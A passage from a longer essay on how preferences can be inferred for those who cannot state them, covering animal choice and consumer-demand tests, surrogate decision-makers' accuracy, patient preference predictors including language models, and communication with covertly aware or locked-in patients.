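In a choice test, researchers offer an animal two or more options and record which one it enters first, spends most time with or consumes most of. *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (Dawkins, 1977) reports one of the earliest such tests. Hens that could move freely between a battery cage and a larger indoor pen showed no preference, and Dawkins suggested that they may not have seen much difference between the two. When the alternative was an outdoor run, hens clearly preferred it to the cage, but those that had lived in battery cages did so only after getting used to the run. Testing those birds only once, on their first day, could have led researchers to conclude that they liked their cages.

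An animal in a preference test may also not be choosing between the options at all. Pfefferle and colleagues describe mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. When researchers put the two drinks at opposite ends of a T-shaped maze, the mice visited both ends equally and hardly drank anything. They were probably just exploring the maze, though their equal visits could be mistaken for indifference between the drinks.

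Some experiences are hard to offer side by side. To find out whether a painkiller helps, researchers can confine an animal alternately in a dotted compartment, where it gets the drug, and a striped one, where it does not. They then stop giving the drug and let the animal choose between the compartments. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, explain this method and warn that other motives, such as an animal's wish to be somewhere familiar, easily distort the result.

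*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining many choices between two options into a single scale. The researchers tried it on people first, because they could check the answer. Participants saw seven photographs in all 21 possible pairs and picked the one in each pair that gave them more positive feelings. About 100 other people had already rated each photograph on a seven-point scale.

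The choices and ratings agreed well. For photographs that ranged from a lake to a boy holding a gun, Pfefferle and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean exactly the same order) with 25 participants in 2017 and again with 16 others in 2019. For a second set of photographs, which people had rated more alike, the correlation was 0.86 with 48 participants. So, at least for people, choices made without words can roughly recover the preferences they state when asked.

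Pfefferle and colleagues then tested six rhesus macaques and eleven mice. The mice compared five drinks, two at a time, for 24 hours with the drinks in one position and 24 hours with them swapped. Each drink received a "worth", and the worths add up to 1:

| Drink | Worth |
|---|---|
| Almond milk | 0.52 |
| Apple juice | 0.30 |
| Water | 0.15 |
| Sour water | 0.02 |
| Bitter water | 0.01 |

The predicted share of the time that a mouse will favour one drink over another is the first drink's worth divided by the sum of the two drinks' worths. (This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the worth in place of exp(β · r).) A mouse should favour almond milk over apple juice about 63% of the time, and apple juice over bitter water about 97% of the time. No mouse had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Neither did the macaques, which chose among two fruit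 juices, water, salty water and bitter water.

A second set of drinks, consisting of water, two weak sugar solutions, a weak salt solution and the sour water, was much less successful. About 32% of the triples were circular. Choosing by coin flip would make 25% of them circular, since two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are circular, so the mice were no more consistent than chance. The model still produced a ranking, with the weaker sugar solution above the stronger one. A stricter definition of preference, requiring a mouse to choose one drink at least 65% of the time, made the results worse because it turned many of the choices into ties.

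The mice may have been unable to taste the differences, or may not have cared about them. Which explanation is true hardly matters to a helper, as long as it notices that the ranking is mostly noise and does not buy sugar based on it.

Testing every pair takes a long time, because n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Pfefferle and colleagues simulated a shortcut in which they removed one drink from the results and put it back using only some of its comparisons. They ranked sour water correctly in 192 of 200 simulations using its comparisons with plain water and bitter water. With bitter water, they used only its comparisons with apple juice and plain water and ranked it correctly in just 15, because mice prefer both of those drinks to bitter water and so neither comparison shows whether it belongs above or below sour water. It is best to compare a new option with the ones likely to rank just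 above and just below it.

### Making the animal pay

Consumer demand tests measure how strongly an animal prefers something, which researchers cannot determine from choice frequencies alone. The animal has to work for access to it, such as by pressing a lever, pushing through a weighted door or crossing water. The researchers then increase the work required and count how often the animal still does it.

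Elasticity measures how steeply demand falls as the price rises. Ignoring the minus sign, it is

log(visits before / visits after) / log(price after / price before).

Suppose an animal visits a nest box 20 times a day when each visit takes 10 lever presses, and the requirement then doubles to 20 presses. If it still visits 18 times, the elasticity is about 0.15. The animal has raised its daily work from 200 presses to 360 to keep nearly all its visits, so the nest box is close to a necessity. If its visits fall to 8, the elasticity is about 1.3 and its daily work drops to 160 presses, which suggests the nest box is more dispensable. In one experiment that Kahnau and colleagues describe in their 2020 review, mice had to work to reach a running wheel or extra tunnels. As the work required increased, they visited the tunnels less often but the wheel just as often as before.

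Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, ran a test of this kind on 12 female mice without removing them from their group. A gate let one mouse at a time out of the home cage and into a second cage with drinks in its corners. In the "free" corner, a mouse could open the door to a drink by poking it once with its nose. In the "working" corner, the number of pokes required started at one and rose by one every day. In both corners, the mouse then had ten seconds to drink. When a mouse went two days in a row without making the required pokes in the working corner, its test with that pair of drinks ended and it got free water.

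Kahnau and colleagues tested eight pairs over about nine months:

| Mice worked for | Free alternative | Highest price paid | Elasticity | Fall in drinking visits when the price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Bitter water | At least 64 pokes | 0.23 | 15% |
| Water | Sour water | 22 | 1.35 | 61% |
| Apple juice | Water | 22 | 1.52 | 65% |
| Almond milk | Water | 18 | 1.62 | 67% |
| Stronger sugar water | Water | 13 | 1.29 | 59% |
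| Weaker sugar water | Water | 8 | 1.09 | 53% |
| Water | Water | 7 | 0.79 | 42% |
| Water | Slightly salty water | 7 | 1.75 | 70% |

The mice strongly disliked the bitter water. Ten of the twelve were still making 64 pokes to avoid it when the researchers ended that run. The group's earlier choice tests had wrongly ranked the weaker sugar water above the stronger. In this test, the mice were willing to make more pokes for the stronger.

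The strangest result is in the row with water in both corners, where mice poked the door up to seven times for water they could have had in the other corner for one poke. Many species will work for food when the same food is freely available, and Kahnau and colleagues suspect that laboratory mice do it because they have so little else to do. The researchers therefore treat seven pokes as a baseline and count only more than seven as evidence about the drink.

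This baseline matters because the method assumes that animals would rather not work. If a mouse enjoys the work, the amount it does overstates how much it wants the drink. An observer who did not know about the seven pokes would have concluded that the mice preferred water from one corner.

Elasticity and the highest number of pokes mice will make for a good can also rank goods differently. Going by elasticity, water with water next door (0.79) looks more necessary than almond milk (1.62), although mice made up to 18 pokes for the almond milk. They drank almond milk far more often when it took few pokes, so they had more to cut back. Kahnau and colleagues sensibly recommend looking at both measures, but a helper choosing between two goods will sometimes find that each measure favors a different one.

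Every mouse got the pairs in the same order, and only seven were left by the end, because four had fallen ill for unrelated reasons and one had died. To check that the survivors hadn't become too old to work, the researchers then offered water against bitter water again, and all seven made up to eight pokes before the researchers stopped the test. This shows that the mice could still do the task, but not that they would have gone on to 64 pokes.

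Even a clean measurement of how hard an animal will work for something can only be compared with measurements of the same kind of work. For example, an experiment can show that a mouse cares more about getting plain water instead of bitter water than about getting almond milk instead of plain water. But nobody knows how a mouse's nose poke compares with a hen's peck, so experiments like this can't show whether the mouse wants plain water more than a hen wants litter to scratch in.

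Even researchers studying the same species, the domestic hen, have disagreed about its preferences. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, Dawkins (1978) found that hens chose a small cage with a grass floor over a larger one with a wire floor. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, Dawkins (1981) reported that hens would enter cages in which they could hardly turn around in order to reach litter. But Lagadic and Faure (1987) measured preferences by having hens work, and concluded in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* that litter was a low priority compared with more space. Both conclusions could be right, since a hen that will enter a tiny cage to scratch in litter for a while may still work harder for more room to live in, but they would lead a farmer who could afford only one improvement to different choices.

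### Teaching the animal to ask

Training can give animals a new way to signal a preference, as it did for the horses that learned to ask for a blanket. Mejdell and colleagues used heat and cold during training to help the horses connect each symbol with its result. Once a horse could choose freely, its trainers rewarded it for touching either symbol, as Mejdell explains in HowStuffWorks' *Horses Can Be Taught to Communicate With Us Using Symbols*. This precaution was important because rewarding only one choice would have taught the horses to make that choice.

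In *The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses*, Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues (2019) then tested the same 23 horses near Trondheim, Norway, in temperatures from −16 to 23 °C. Each horse spent two hours outdoors, with or without a blanket according to its owner's habit. It then chose between "no change" and having the blanket taken off, or put on if it wasn't wearing one.

The horses' requests depended on the weather. Below −10 °C, horses already wearing a blanket kept it in 80% of tests, and horses without one asked for it in 90%. Few horses wanted a blanket above 10 °C and none did above 20 °C, although Mejdell and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that many owners use them in warm weather too. Horses were more likely to want a blanket in rain and less likely to in sunshine. On a cloudy day at −1 °C, all four horses tested kept their blankets on, but on a sunny day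 at −5 °C, four out of six asked to have theirs removed.

But a horse's choice also depended on whether it was already wearing a blanket. On a calm, cloudy, dry day, horses with a blanket were equally likely to keep it or give it up at 6 °C, while horses without one were equally likely to choose one or stay without at −2 °C. The fitted model implies that at 2 °C a horse with a blanket would keep it about two times in three and a horse without one would stay without about seven times in ten, so most horses would choose "no change" in either case.

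Mejdell and colleagues suggest that horses ask for a change only when they feel uncomfortably hot or cold, and that horses which rarely wear blankets get used to the cold. The two groups were mostly different animals, so it's hard to know how much of the gap between them comes from habit. If horses do ask only when uncomfortable, both answers are honest, and a horse at 2 °C has no strong preference. An owner may read "no change" as "I like my blanket", but the answer still reflects the owner's routine more than the horse's preference.

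The horses' preferences also varied a lot. One horse that usually went without a blanket asked for one in 87.5% of its tests and another in only 22%, so following the average of all 23 horses would have suited neither.

### Listening to calls

Even without training, some animals make sounds that are evidence of how they feel. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, describe the calls of rats, many of which are too high for people to hear. Rats call at around 50 kHz when they play, and they find recordings of these calls rewarding. After an electric shock to the feet, they call at around 22 kHz. Researchers have used such calls to show that tickling is good for rats and that killing them by slowly filling a chamber with carbon dioxide is bad for them.

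Mice also call, but Jirkof and colleagues report that nobody had found a pitch or pattern that reliably separates their good states from their bad ones. When researchers tested different gases for killing mice, they detected no distress calls. This is weak evidence that the mice did not mind the gases, because mice may not have a call for this kind of distress.

More recent projects use machine learning to look for structure in animal sounds. In 2025 Google announced DolphinGemma, a model it built with Georgia Tech and the Wild Dolphin Project, a research group that has recorded Atlantic spotted dolphins for decades. The model takes a sequence of dolphin sounds and predicts the sounds likely to come next. This may help researchers find recurring patterns in recordings that would take years to sort by ear. But a model can predict the next sound without containing any information about what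 the dolphin wants.

In *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo vocal system*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) recorded what was happening whenever wild bonobos called and used this to estimate what each call meant. They found combinations of calls whose meanings appeared to depend on the meanings of their parts. This is an advance on the view that animal calls are just a list of separate signals. But the researchers inferred the meanings from situations that observers could recognise and write down, such as feeding or travelling, so the data would not show a bonobo's wish for something the observers had not thought to record.

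To learn what an animal wants when it calls, researchers have to find out what it accepts in response. If a dolphin stops making a certain whistle when it gets a scarf but continues when it gets seaweed, that is evidence that it wanted the scarf. The Wild Dolphin Project has been trying something similar by pairing artificial whistles with objects dolphins like, and hopes the dolphins will copy the whistles to ask for them. This is closer to the horses' symbols than to translating dolphins' own whistles, and the dolphins could ask only for objects the researchers bring.

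### What a preference leaves out

An animal's choice depends on what else is available, so there is no single figure for how much a mouse wants water. In Kahnau and colleagues' experiment, the most pokes any mouse made to get tap water was 7 when the alternative was more tap water, 22 when it was sour water and at least 64 when it was bitter water. Choice also depends on the animal's condition. Dawkins found that hens usually preferred a cage with litter and no food to a wire cage with food, but hungry hens chose the food.

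Choices also vary from day to day and between animals. Maia and Volpato (2016), in *A history-based method to estimate animal preference*, let 24 young Nile tilapia, a species of fish, choose among four background colours for an hour a day on ten days. They gave recent days more weight, so that one odd day would not decide the result but a lasting change would eventually show. By the end, 19 of the fish showed a clear preference. Of the 11 that preferred a single colour, five chose red, three green, two yellow and one blue.

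Maia and Volpato's method always finds at least one preferred colour, because it compares the time a fish spends at each colour with the average for all four. Like the dog choosing between two kennels, a fish could dislike every colour and still be recorded as preferring one.

An animal may prefer things that aren't good for it. Kahnau and colleagues' 2020 review notes that many animals love saccharin, although it contains no calories, and that they may prefer alcohol, although it harms them. A choice test alone therefore can't show that farm or laboratory animals are doing well.

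A preference also does not show that the animal suffers without the thing it prefers. A mouse that would make 18 pokes to get almond milk is probably not miserable in a cage without any. Elastic demand seems to be a sign that an animal can do without something, but Pfefferle and colleagues warn that it is not proof. Kahnau and colleagues repeat Dawkins's example of a caged bird whose species migrates in autumn. The bird has food and warmth and no need to go anywhere, yet its urge to migrate may be so strong that it suffers from being unable to leave.

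One way to test whether a preference matters to an animal's welfare is to take away what it prefers and look for signs of distress. *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)* (Campbell and Lee, 2025) describes an experiment on brown shrimp, which normally bury themselves in sand up to their eyes. When a clear plastic barrier kept them from burying, they turned darker whether their background was black or white, and the researchers interpreted this as probable stress. Another way is to give animals what they prefer and see whether they seem better off. In *Welfare-improving enrichments greatly reduce hens' startle responses*, researchers moved hens into large pens with perches, sand and peat, and watched them for 60 days to confirm that they preferred these surroundings to a mock-up of a plain pen. The hens became much less jumpy, but their results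 hardly changed on a second common test of mood, which measures how optimistically an animal reacts to an ambiguous signal.

Shrimp and prawns also choose between shelters and avoid water with too much copper. Campbell and Lee point out that scientists still dispute whether these animals feel anything, but a choice test works just as well either way. It can show that a prawn consistently goes to the densest vegetation, and a helper could provide that vegetation even if nobody knows whether it matters to the prawn.

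### Does the ant choose, or the colony?

With a horse or a mouse, it is at least clear who is choosing. It is less clear with ants, because they live in colonies, and a worker and its colony can choose differently between the same options.

*Temnothorax* ants nest in small cavities, such as cracks in rock, and prefer dark ones with narrow entrances. When something destroys their nest, scouts search for another and the colony moves. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave ants a choice between two nests that each had one advantage, so neither was clearly better. They then added a third nest that was plainly worse than one of the two. This should not have changed how the ants ranked the first two, but ants choosing alone changed their preference depending on which inferior nest was added, while whole colonies stayed consistent.

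In the Boltzmann formula, which the standard methods use, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the rewards of A and B, so adding C should not change them. Adding a third nest changed these odds for single ants but not for colonies. An observer who fitted the formula to a single ant's choices would therefore infer different preferences depending on whether the third nest was present.

Sasaki and Pratt (2012) found a similar difference in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*. They offered ants either two nests, one good and one poor, or eight nests, half of them good. Lone ants were more likely to end up in a poor nest when there were eight to choose from, but colonies did about as well with eight as with two.

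The likely explanation is that a colony divides up the work. Most scouts visit only one site. A scout recruits others sooner to a good site than to a poor one, those ants recruit more, and once enough have gathered at a site they start carrying the rest of the colony there. A lone ant has to visit several nests and compare them, and the third nest can distort that comparison. The colony reliably picks one nest over another even though hardly any of its ants compare them.

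When an ant colony prefers nest A to nest B, there may be no individual ant that has this preference. The workers' brains might hold many records that a particular nest is good, but none that A is better than B.

A helper can infer a colony's preferences more easily than a single ant's, because the colony chooses more consistently and the workers' behaviour evolved to serve the colony's survival. But consistency is not evidence that the colony feels or wants anything in the way a horse might, since a market can settle on a stable price without wanting it. If anything in the nest can be comfortable or uncomfortable, it is presumably an ant, and a single ant's ranking of nests changes when somebody adds one that it would never choose. A helper who tested lone ants could therefore build a different nest from one who tested whole colonies, even if both worked carefully.

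## How accurate are inferences about people who cannot speak for themselves?

When mice work hard for almond milk, researchers infer that they want it, but the mice cannot confirm this. With people, researchers can sometimes compare an inference about what someone wants with that person's own answer. A woman with advanced dementia may have told her family years ago which treatments she would refuse, and some patients who seem unconscious can respond through a brain scanner.

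### What relatives get wrong

When a patient cannot make a medical decision, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, either a close relative or someone the patient chose in advance. The surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made.

Nobody can find out what a patient in a coma wants at that moment, so researchers test surrogates on imaginary cases while the patient can still answer. In one case, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, attached to a breathing machine and unlikely to wake up. The patient says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer.

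Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) combined 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 imaginary cases, and the surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists results from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

A score like this means little unless we know how much patients agree with one another. If nine patients in ten would refuse a treatment, someone who knows only that can be right 90% of the time by always predicting refusal. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007) studied 2,750 married couples, mostly in their sixties. The couples imagined having a serious illness with very little chance of survival. In one version they were mentally intact but in severe and constant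 pain, and in the other they had little pain but could barely speak, walk or recognise people. Everyone said whether they would continue all treatment or stop all life-prolonging treatment, and one partner in each couple also predicted the other's answer.

| Way of predicting the partner's answer | Correct in the pain case | Correct in the impairment case |
|---|---|---|
| What the husbands and wives actually predicted | 74.1% | 87.0% |
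| Matching predictions to partners by chance | 68.8% | 85.5% |
| Assuming that the partner wants the same as oneself | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| Always predicting "stop" | 79.9% | 92.5% |

(The last two rows are calculated from how many couples agreed and how many partners wanted to stop.) The husbands' and wives' predictions were only about 17% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy in the pain case, and about 10% in the other. They would have been right more often if they had said "stop" every time. But that would be a terrible rule in a hospital, because following it would lead to the death of every patient who wanted to go on living, as one partner in five did in the pain case.

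High overall accuracy can hide a failure to identify the few people who would choose differently from the majority. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Of the 200 patients, 195 would have accepted it, and the surrogates identified only one of the five who would have refused.

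Much of the error comes from projection, in which people mistake their own preferences for someone else's. Moorman and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influence of the predictor's own preferences on each prediction from the influence of her partner's. Her own preferences had more influence. They correlated almost as strongly with what she said her partner wanted (0.74) as with what she said she wanted for herself (0.85).

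Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at surrogates who had wrongly predicted the preferences of seriously ill hospital patients. Of 144 wrong predictions about resuscitation, 62.5% matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. Of 294 wrong predictions about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, 88.4% did. Many wrong predictions would match by chance because there were only two possible answers, so the 62.5% is weaker evidence of projection than it looks. This is also a slightly different kind of projection, because what a daughter wants for her father may not be what she would want for herself.

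Projection, which is the assumption of likeness again, is a reasonable method. The table shows that a wife who assumed her husband agreed with her would have done about as well as the wives and husbands who tried to predict. But projection fails whenever two people differ, and those are the cases in which a prediction is most useful.

Neither the 2006 review nor Moorman and colleagues found that surrogates were more accurate after discussing the patient's wishes, or when the patient had chosen them. *I Wish I Knew*, a more recent study of couples, cites evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". But one small study in the dementia review linked earlier discussion to better predictions, and Moorman and colleagues mention a programme that worked, in which a health professional guided the conversation shortly before major surgery. Perhaps the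 usual conversation is too vague to settle specific questions, such as whether the patient would want a breathing machine.

Surrogates make some errors because patients change their minds. Moorman and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of participants changed their wishes about life-sustaining treatment within two years. A surrogate who relied on a conversation from before such a change would be wrong even if they remembered it perfectly.

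Surrogates may also be aiming at something other than the choice the patient would make. According to *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, people expect others to take about as much risk as they would themselves, but they take less risk when deciding for others. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. A surrogate can therefore know what the patient would choose and still choose something else, and tests of prediction do not measure this.

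### Predicting from strangers' answers

If relatives mostly predict what is typical, a simple rule might do just as well. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the team behind the 2006 review, tested one. The rule was that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise does not. It was based on surveys of Americans in general, so it used no information about the individual patient. In the cases where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

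Shalowitz and colleagues call the rule very preliminary, and think both scores were high because these cases were easier than most. Still, it is striking that people who knew the patient did no better than the rule, on average, in these cases. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the rule is a prior, and knowing the patient should provide evidence that improves on it.

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a better version in 2014, called a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, it would use large surveys to relate people's treatment wishes to their age, religion, education and other characteristics. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first one built with machine learning. Researchers trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and tested them on people left out of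 the training. The models were up to 70.6% accurate in predicting whether someone would want resuscitation. Even the simplest model, which used only demographic data, was more accurate than the person's own partner.

Large language models have shown similar accuracy. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, describes a test in which GPT-4 saw some of a patient's choices between two cancer treatments and predicted the others. The treatments differed in expected survival, long-term survival, health limitations and cost. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports an average accuracy of 70.5%. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% after five sample choices to 64% after ten and levelled off.

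This result is less impressive than it sounds. The 50 "patients" were synthetic, although the researchers derived them from real people's choices. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues add in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the figure of about 70% comes from data in which preferences were much alike, and that it was unclear whether language models could predict the choices of people who differ from the average. Always predicting "stop" has the same weakness. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and newer ones may do better.

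The accuracy of these inferences is limited by how consistent people are. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), researchers asked over 2,000 people more than 500 questions and gave their answers to language models. The models then simulated each person's answers to further questions. These "digital twins" were right 71.7% of the time. When the people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time. A score of 80% on this test would therefore be close to the practical limit, and the digital twins were about 10 percentage points below it.

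Digital twins did worse in other tests. In a study of consumer choices reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), they predicted individuals' choices less than 60% of the time. The human participants showed the attraction effect, where adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, much as a third nest changed the choices of single ants. The digital twins did not, so they were more consistent than the people they were supposed to imitate, and a helper who relied on them would miss this effect.

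Some ethicists object even to accurate patient preference predictors because they think a decision about someone's treatment should rest on that person's values, not on what people of the same age or income tend to want. One response is to fine-tune a language model on the individual's own writing, including social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends this proposal, while *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues against it. Whether it would be more accurate depends on whether people's writing contains anything relevant, and posts about sport and family may reveal little about someone's views on treatments such as feeding tubes.

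### Choosing without words

Many people with profound intellectual disabilities have never been able to say what they want, so there is no earlier statement to consult. Behaviour analysts, who study how consequences affect what people do, use a method called stimulus preference assessment. It resembles the choice tests researchers use with animals, though it was originally meant to find rewards for teaching.

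*Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* recounts that the earliest version of preference assessment presented one item at a time and recorded whether the person approached it. With this method, someone who reaches for everything appears to like everything equally. Later researchers made people choose between items, which better predicted which ones would work as rewards. *Food Selectivity in Children with Autism* describes the paired version, in which every item appears with every other item and is ranked by the share of trials in which the person picks it.

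*Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* describes how clinicians tried to find out which of six items Farah, who was receiving treatment for self-injury, liked best. They first put several items in front of her at once, but after 12 trials there was no clear order. They then offered the items two at a time, showing her each of the 15 possible pairs twice, for 30 trials in all. This produced a ranking, with bubbles first, a pin toy second, and a book last.

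Researchers can check a ranking by seeing whether the person will do more work for the items near the top. *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment* (Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer, 2026) used this check for forms of social interaction. Two autistic participants chose between pictures of interactions, then performed tasks of increasing difficulty to earn either a favourite or a less preferred one. The favourites were the more effective rewards across the tasks. This shows that the method can work, but two participants are too few to show how often it does, a common limitation in this field.

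*Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* cites research showing that preference assessments identify rewards more reliably than parents or carers do. This fits the evidence on surrogates, and the test is arguably fairer to carers, because it concerns toys and snacks they see the person use every day. The impossibility theorem still applies, since working for something is also behaviour. But anyone who accepts that people generally work for what they want can use the second measurement to check the first.

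The method also deals with two problems from the animal studies. In *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, participants chose between short animations of social interactions. Before the assessment, researchers let them experience the result of picking each animation, so that they would know what each choice led to. One of the eight options was a control that led to nothing, so a person who disliked all the interactions could pick that, whereas the fish choosing between four colours had no way to reject them all.

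The other seven options came mostly from interviews with clinicians, so the person could choose only among things that somebody had thought of. *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* describes a case in which nobody had mentioned something the person liked. Its four participants could still speak, so researchers could compare their choices with what they and their carers said. The three sources mostly agreed. But Dorothy and her carers all named drawing and none of them mentioned puzzles, yet a puzzle turned out to be among her favourites. Luka's carers said he liked cards, which did not rank highly when he chose for himself.

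### Patients who seem unresponsive

After a severe brain injury, some patients are awake but never respond to anything doctors ask them to do. Some of these patients are aware but cannot move, although doctors long took the lack of response as a sign that such patients were not aware.

*Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* describes how researchers detect awareness in patients who show no visible response. They put the patient in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and ask her to imagine playing tennis or visiting her home. Healthy volunteers' brains respond differently to the two requests. If the patient's brain shows the same changes at the right times, she must have understood the request and acted on it. Researchers can run a similar test at the bedside with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through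 the scalp. Doctors say that patients who pass without any visible response have cognitive motor dissociation, or covert awareness.

The first large study suggested that about 10% of patients diagnosed as unresponsive could do this. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, a later study of 353 adults at six centres, found this ability in 60 (25%) of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands. It was more common in patients who were younger, those who had been injured longer ago, and those whose brain damage came from a physical injury. The patients were not a random sample, so the figure may differ for unresponsive patients in general.

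The test also misses many people. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the study, notes that only 38% of the patients who visibly responded to commands passed it. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that an unresponsive patient can follow commands. If the test detects 38% of such patients and never gives a false positive, a failed test should lower her estimate only to about 29%. Nobody knows whether the test detects covertly aware patients at the same rate, but failing it doesn't justify concluding that a patient is unaware.

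Observers assumed that a patient who wanted to respond would have done so. This mistake differs from projection. Like the carer whose patient could not lift his juice, the observers thought the patient could do something that he could not.

Once a patient can produce two distinguishable patterns of brain activity on request, she can use them to answer yes-or-no questions. Researchers ask her to imagine tennis for "yes" and her home for "no", and begin with questions whose answers her family can confirm, such as her father's name. If she gets these right, they have some reason to trust her answers to questions that nobody else can answer.

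Such a channel carries at most one bit per answer, so it suits short questions about the present, such as whether the patient is in pain or wants the radio on. If the answer matters, researchers can ask again, or ask the opposite question and see whether the answer flips. It is much harder to use for a question like whether to continue life support, because she might mean "yes, but not like this" or "not until I have seen my son" and can't say either. A correct answer about her father's name also doesn't show that she understands her prognosis. As with the horses and their blankets, somebody else has to think of the question, so a patient who is worried about her dog can't bring it up.

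*Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* argues that outsiders' intuitions may be a poor guide to what life is like after such an injury. It therefore disputes the view that finding awareness in such a patient is a reason to let her die because conscious life in that condition must involve terrible suffering. Its main evidence comes from people in a similar position who can answer questions in full.

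### How outsiders rate a life

People with locked-in syndrome cannot speak or move their limbs, but they are cognitively intact and can often communicate by moving their eyes. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of the research, reports that patients' quality of life is better than their carers and relatives assume.

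*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* gives figures from a survey of 65 patients. Of those who responded, 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. However, 40% were dissatisfied with their social participation, only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 7% wished for euthanasia.

*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed 39 patients for six years. Quality of life stayed the same or improved for nearly three quarters of them, and how disabled they were at the start did not predict how they rated their lives at the end. Patients whose health got worse, such as those who now needed a feeding tube, did not differ significantly from the rest.

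The patients in these samples were probably somewhat happier than locked-in patients as a whole. Patients who felt worst may have been less willing to fill in a questionnaire, and a six-year follow-up leaves out everyone who died before it. But only a very large bias could explain the gap between the 72% figure and the misery that outsiders expect.

Patients also misjudge what they themselves would want if they became severely disabled. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube, a feeding tube or constant care as no better than death. But many people who become severely disabled adapt in ways they did not foresee. Someone who imagines being paralysed thinks of what she would lose, and finds it hard to imagine having got used to it. Moorman and colleagues suggest that surrogates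 also misjudge their own future wishes, and then attribute those mistaken wishes to the person they are deciding for.

Locked-in patients who are happy do not necessarily want doctors to do everything possible to keep them alive. In the same survey, 72% said they were happy, and 58% said they would not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% were happy and would still refuse resuscitation. A relative could wrongly assume that one of these patients was miserable, or could know that the patient was happy and wrongly infer that they wanted resuscitation.

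This also makes the studies of surrogates harder to interpret. They count a surrogate as correct if she predicts what the patient says while healthy enough to answer. If the patient would feel differently once disabled, the studies would count a surrogate who predicted that change as wrong.

### People who never had the concepts

All of these checks depend on people who can answer at some point or can choose between things they understand. Surrogates predict the choices of patients who know roughly what a coma is. Covertly aware patients learned language before their injuries, and people with locked-in syndrome can say whether they want resuscitation because they know what it means to die.

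*Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes the factual part of substituted judgment as asking what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if able to decide. For someone with advanced dementia, letters and old conversations provide evidence about this. There is no comparable evidence for someone who has never been able to decide because of a profound intellectual disability since birth, although courts have sometimes had to rule on such cases.

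A paired-choice assessment can show that he prefers bubbles to a book, and whether he will work for them. If he pulls out a feeding tube, that is evidence that the tube bothers him, but not that he would rather die than keep it, because as far as anyone can tell he has never compared the two. His parents may be confident about what he would want, but so were many of the husbands and wives in Wisconsin, and their partners could tell them when they were wrong. A predictor trained on other people's answers would produce a percentage for him too, but those people had all understood the question.

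## What can be inferred about things the subject cannot understand?

A man who has never understood death still chooses between bubbles and a book, and Conitzer's ants still choose between crumbs. However many of these choices we observe, we can't infer from them alone any preference about the feeding tube or the spaceship.

### Why more evidence does not help

Suppose an observer knows far more about ants than any real observer does. She knows exactly how they choose, so the theorem about unknown rationality does not apply, and she knows how they rank every outcome they can represent. Two reward functions still fit everything she knows. They agree about crumbs, nests and anteaters, and differ only about travel close to the speed of light, which one ranks high and the other low.

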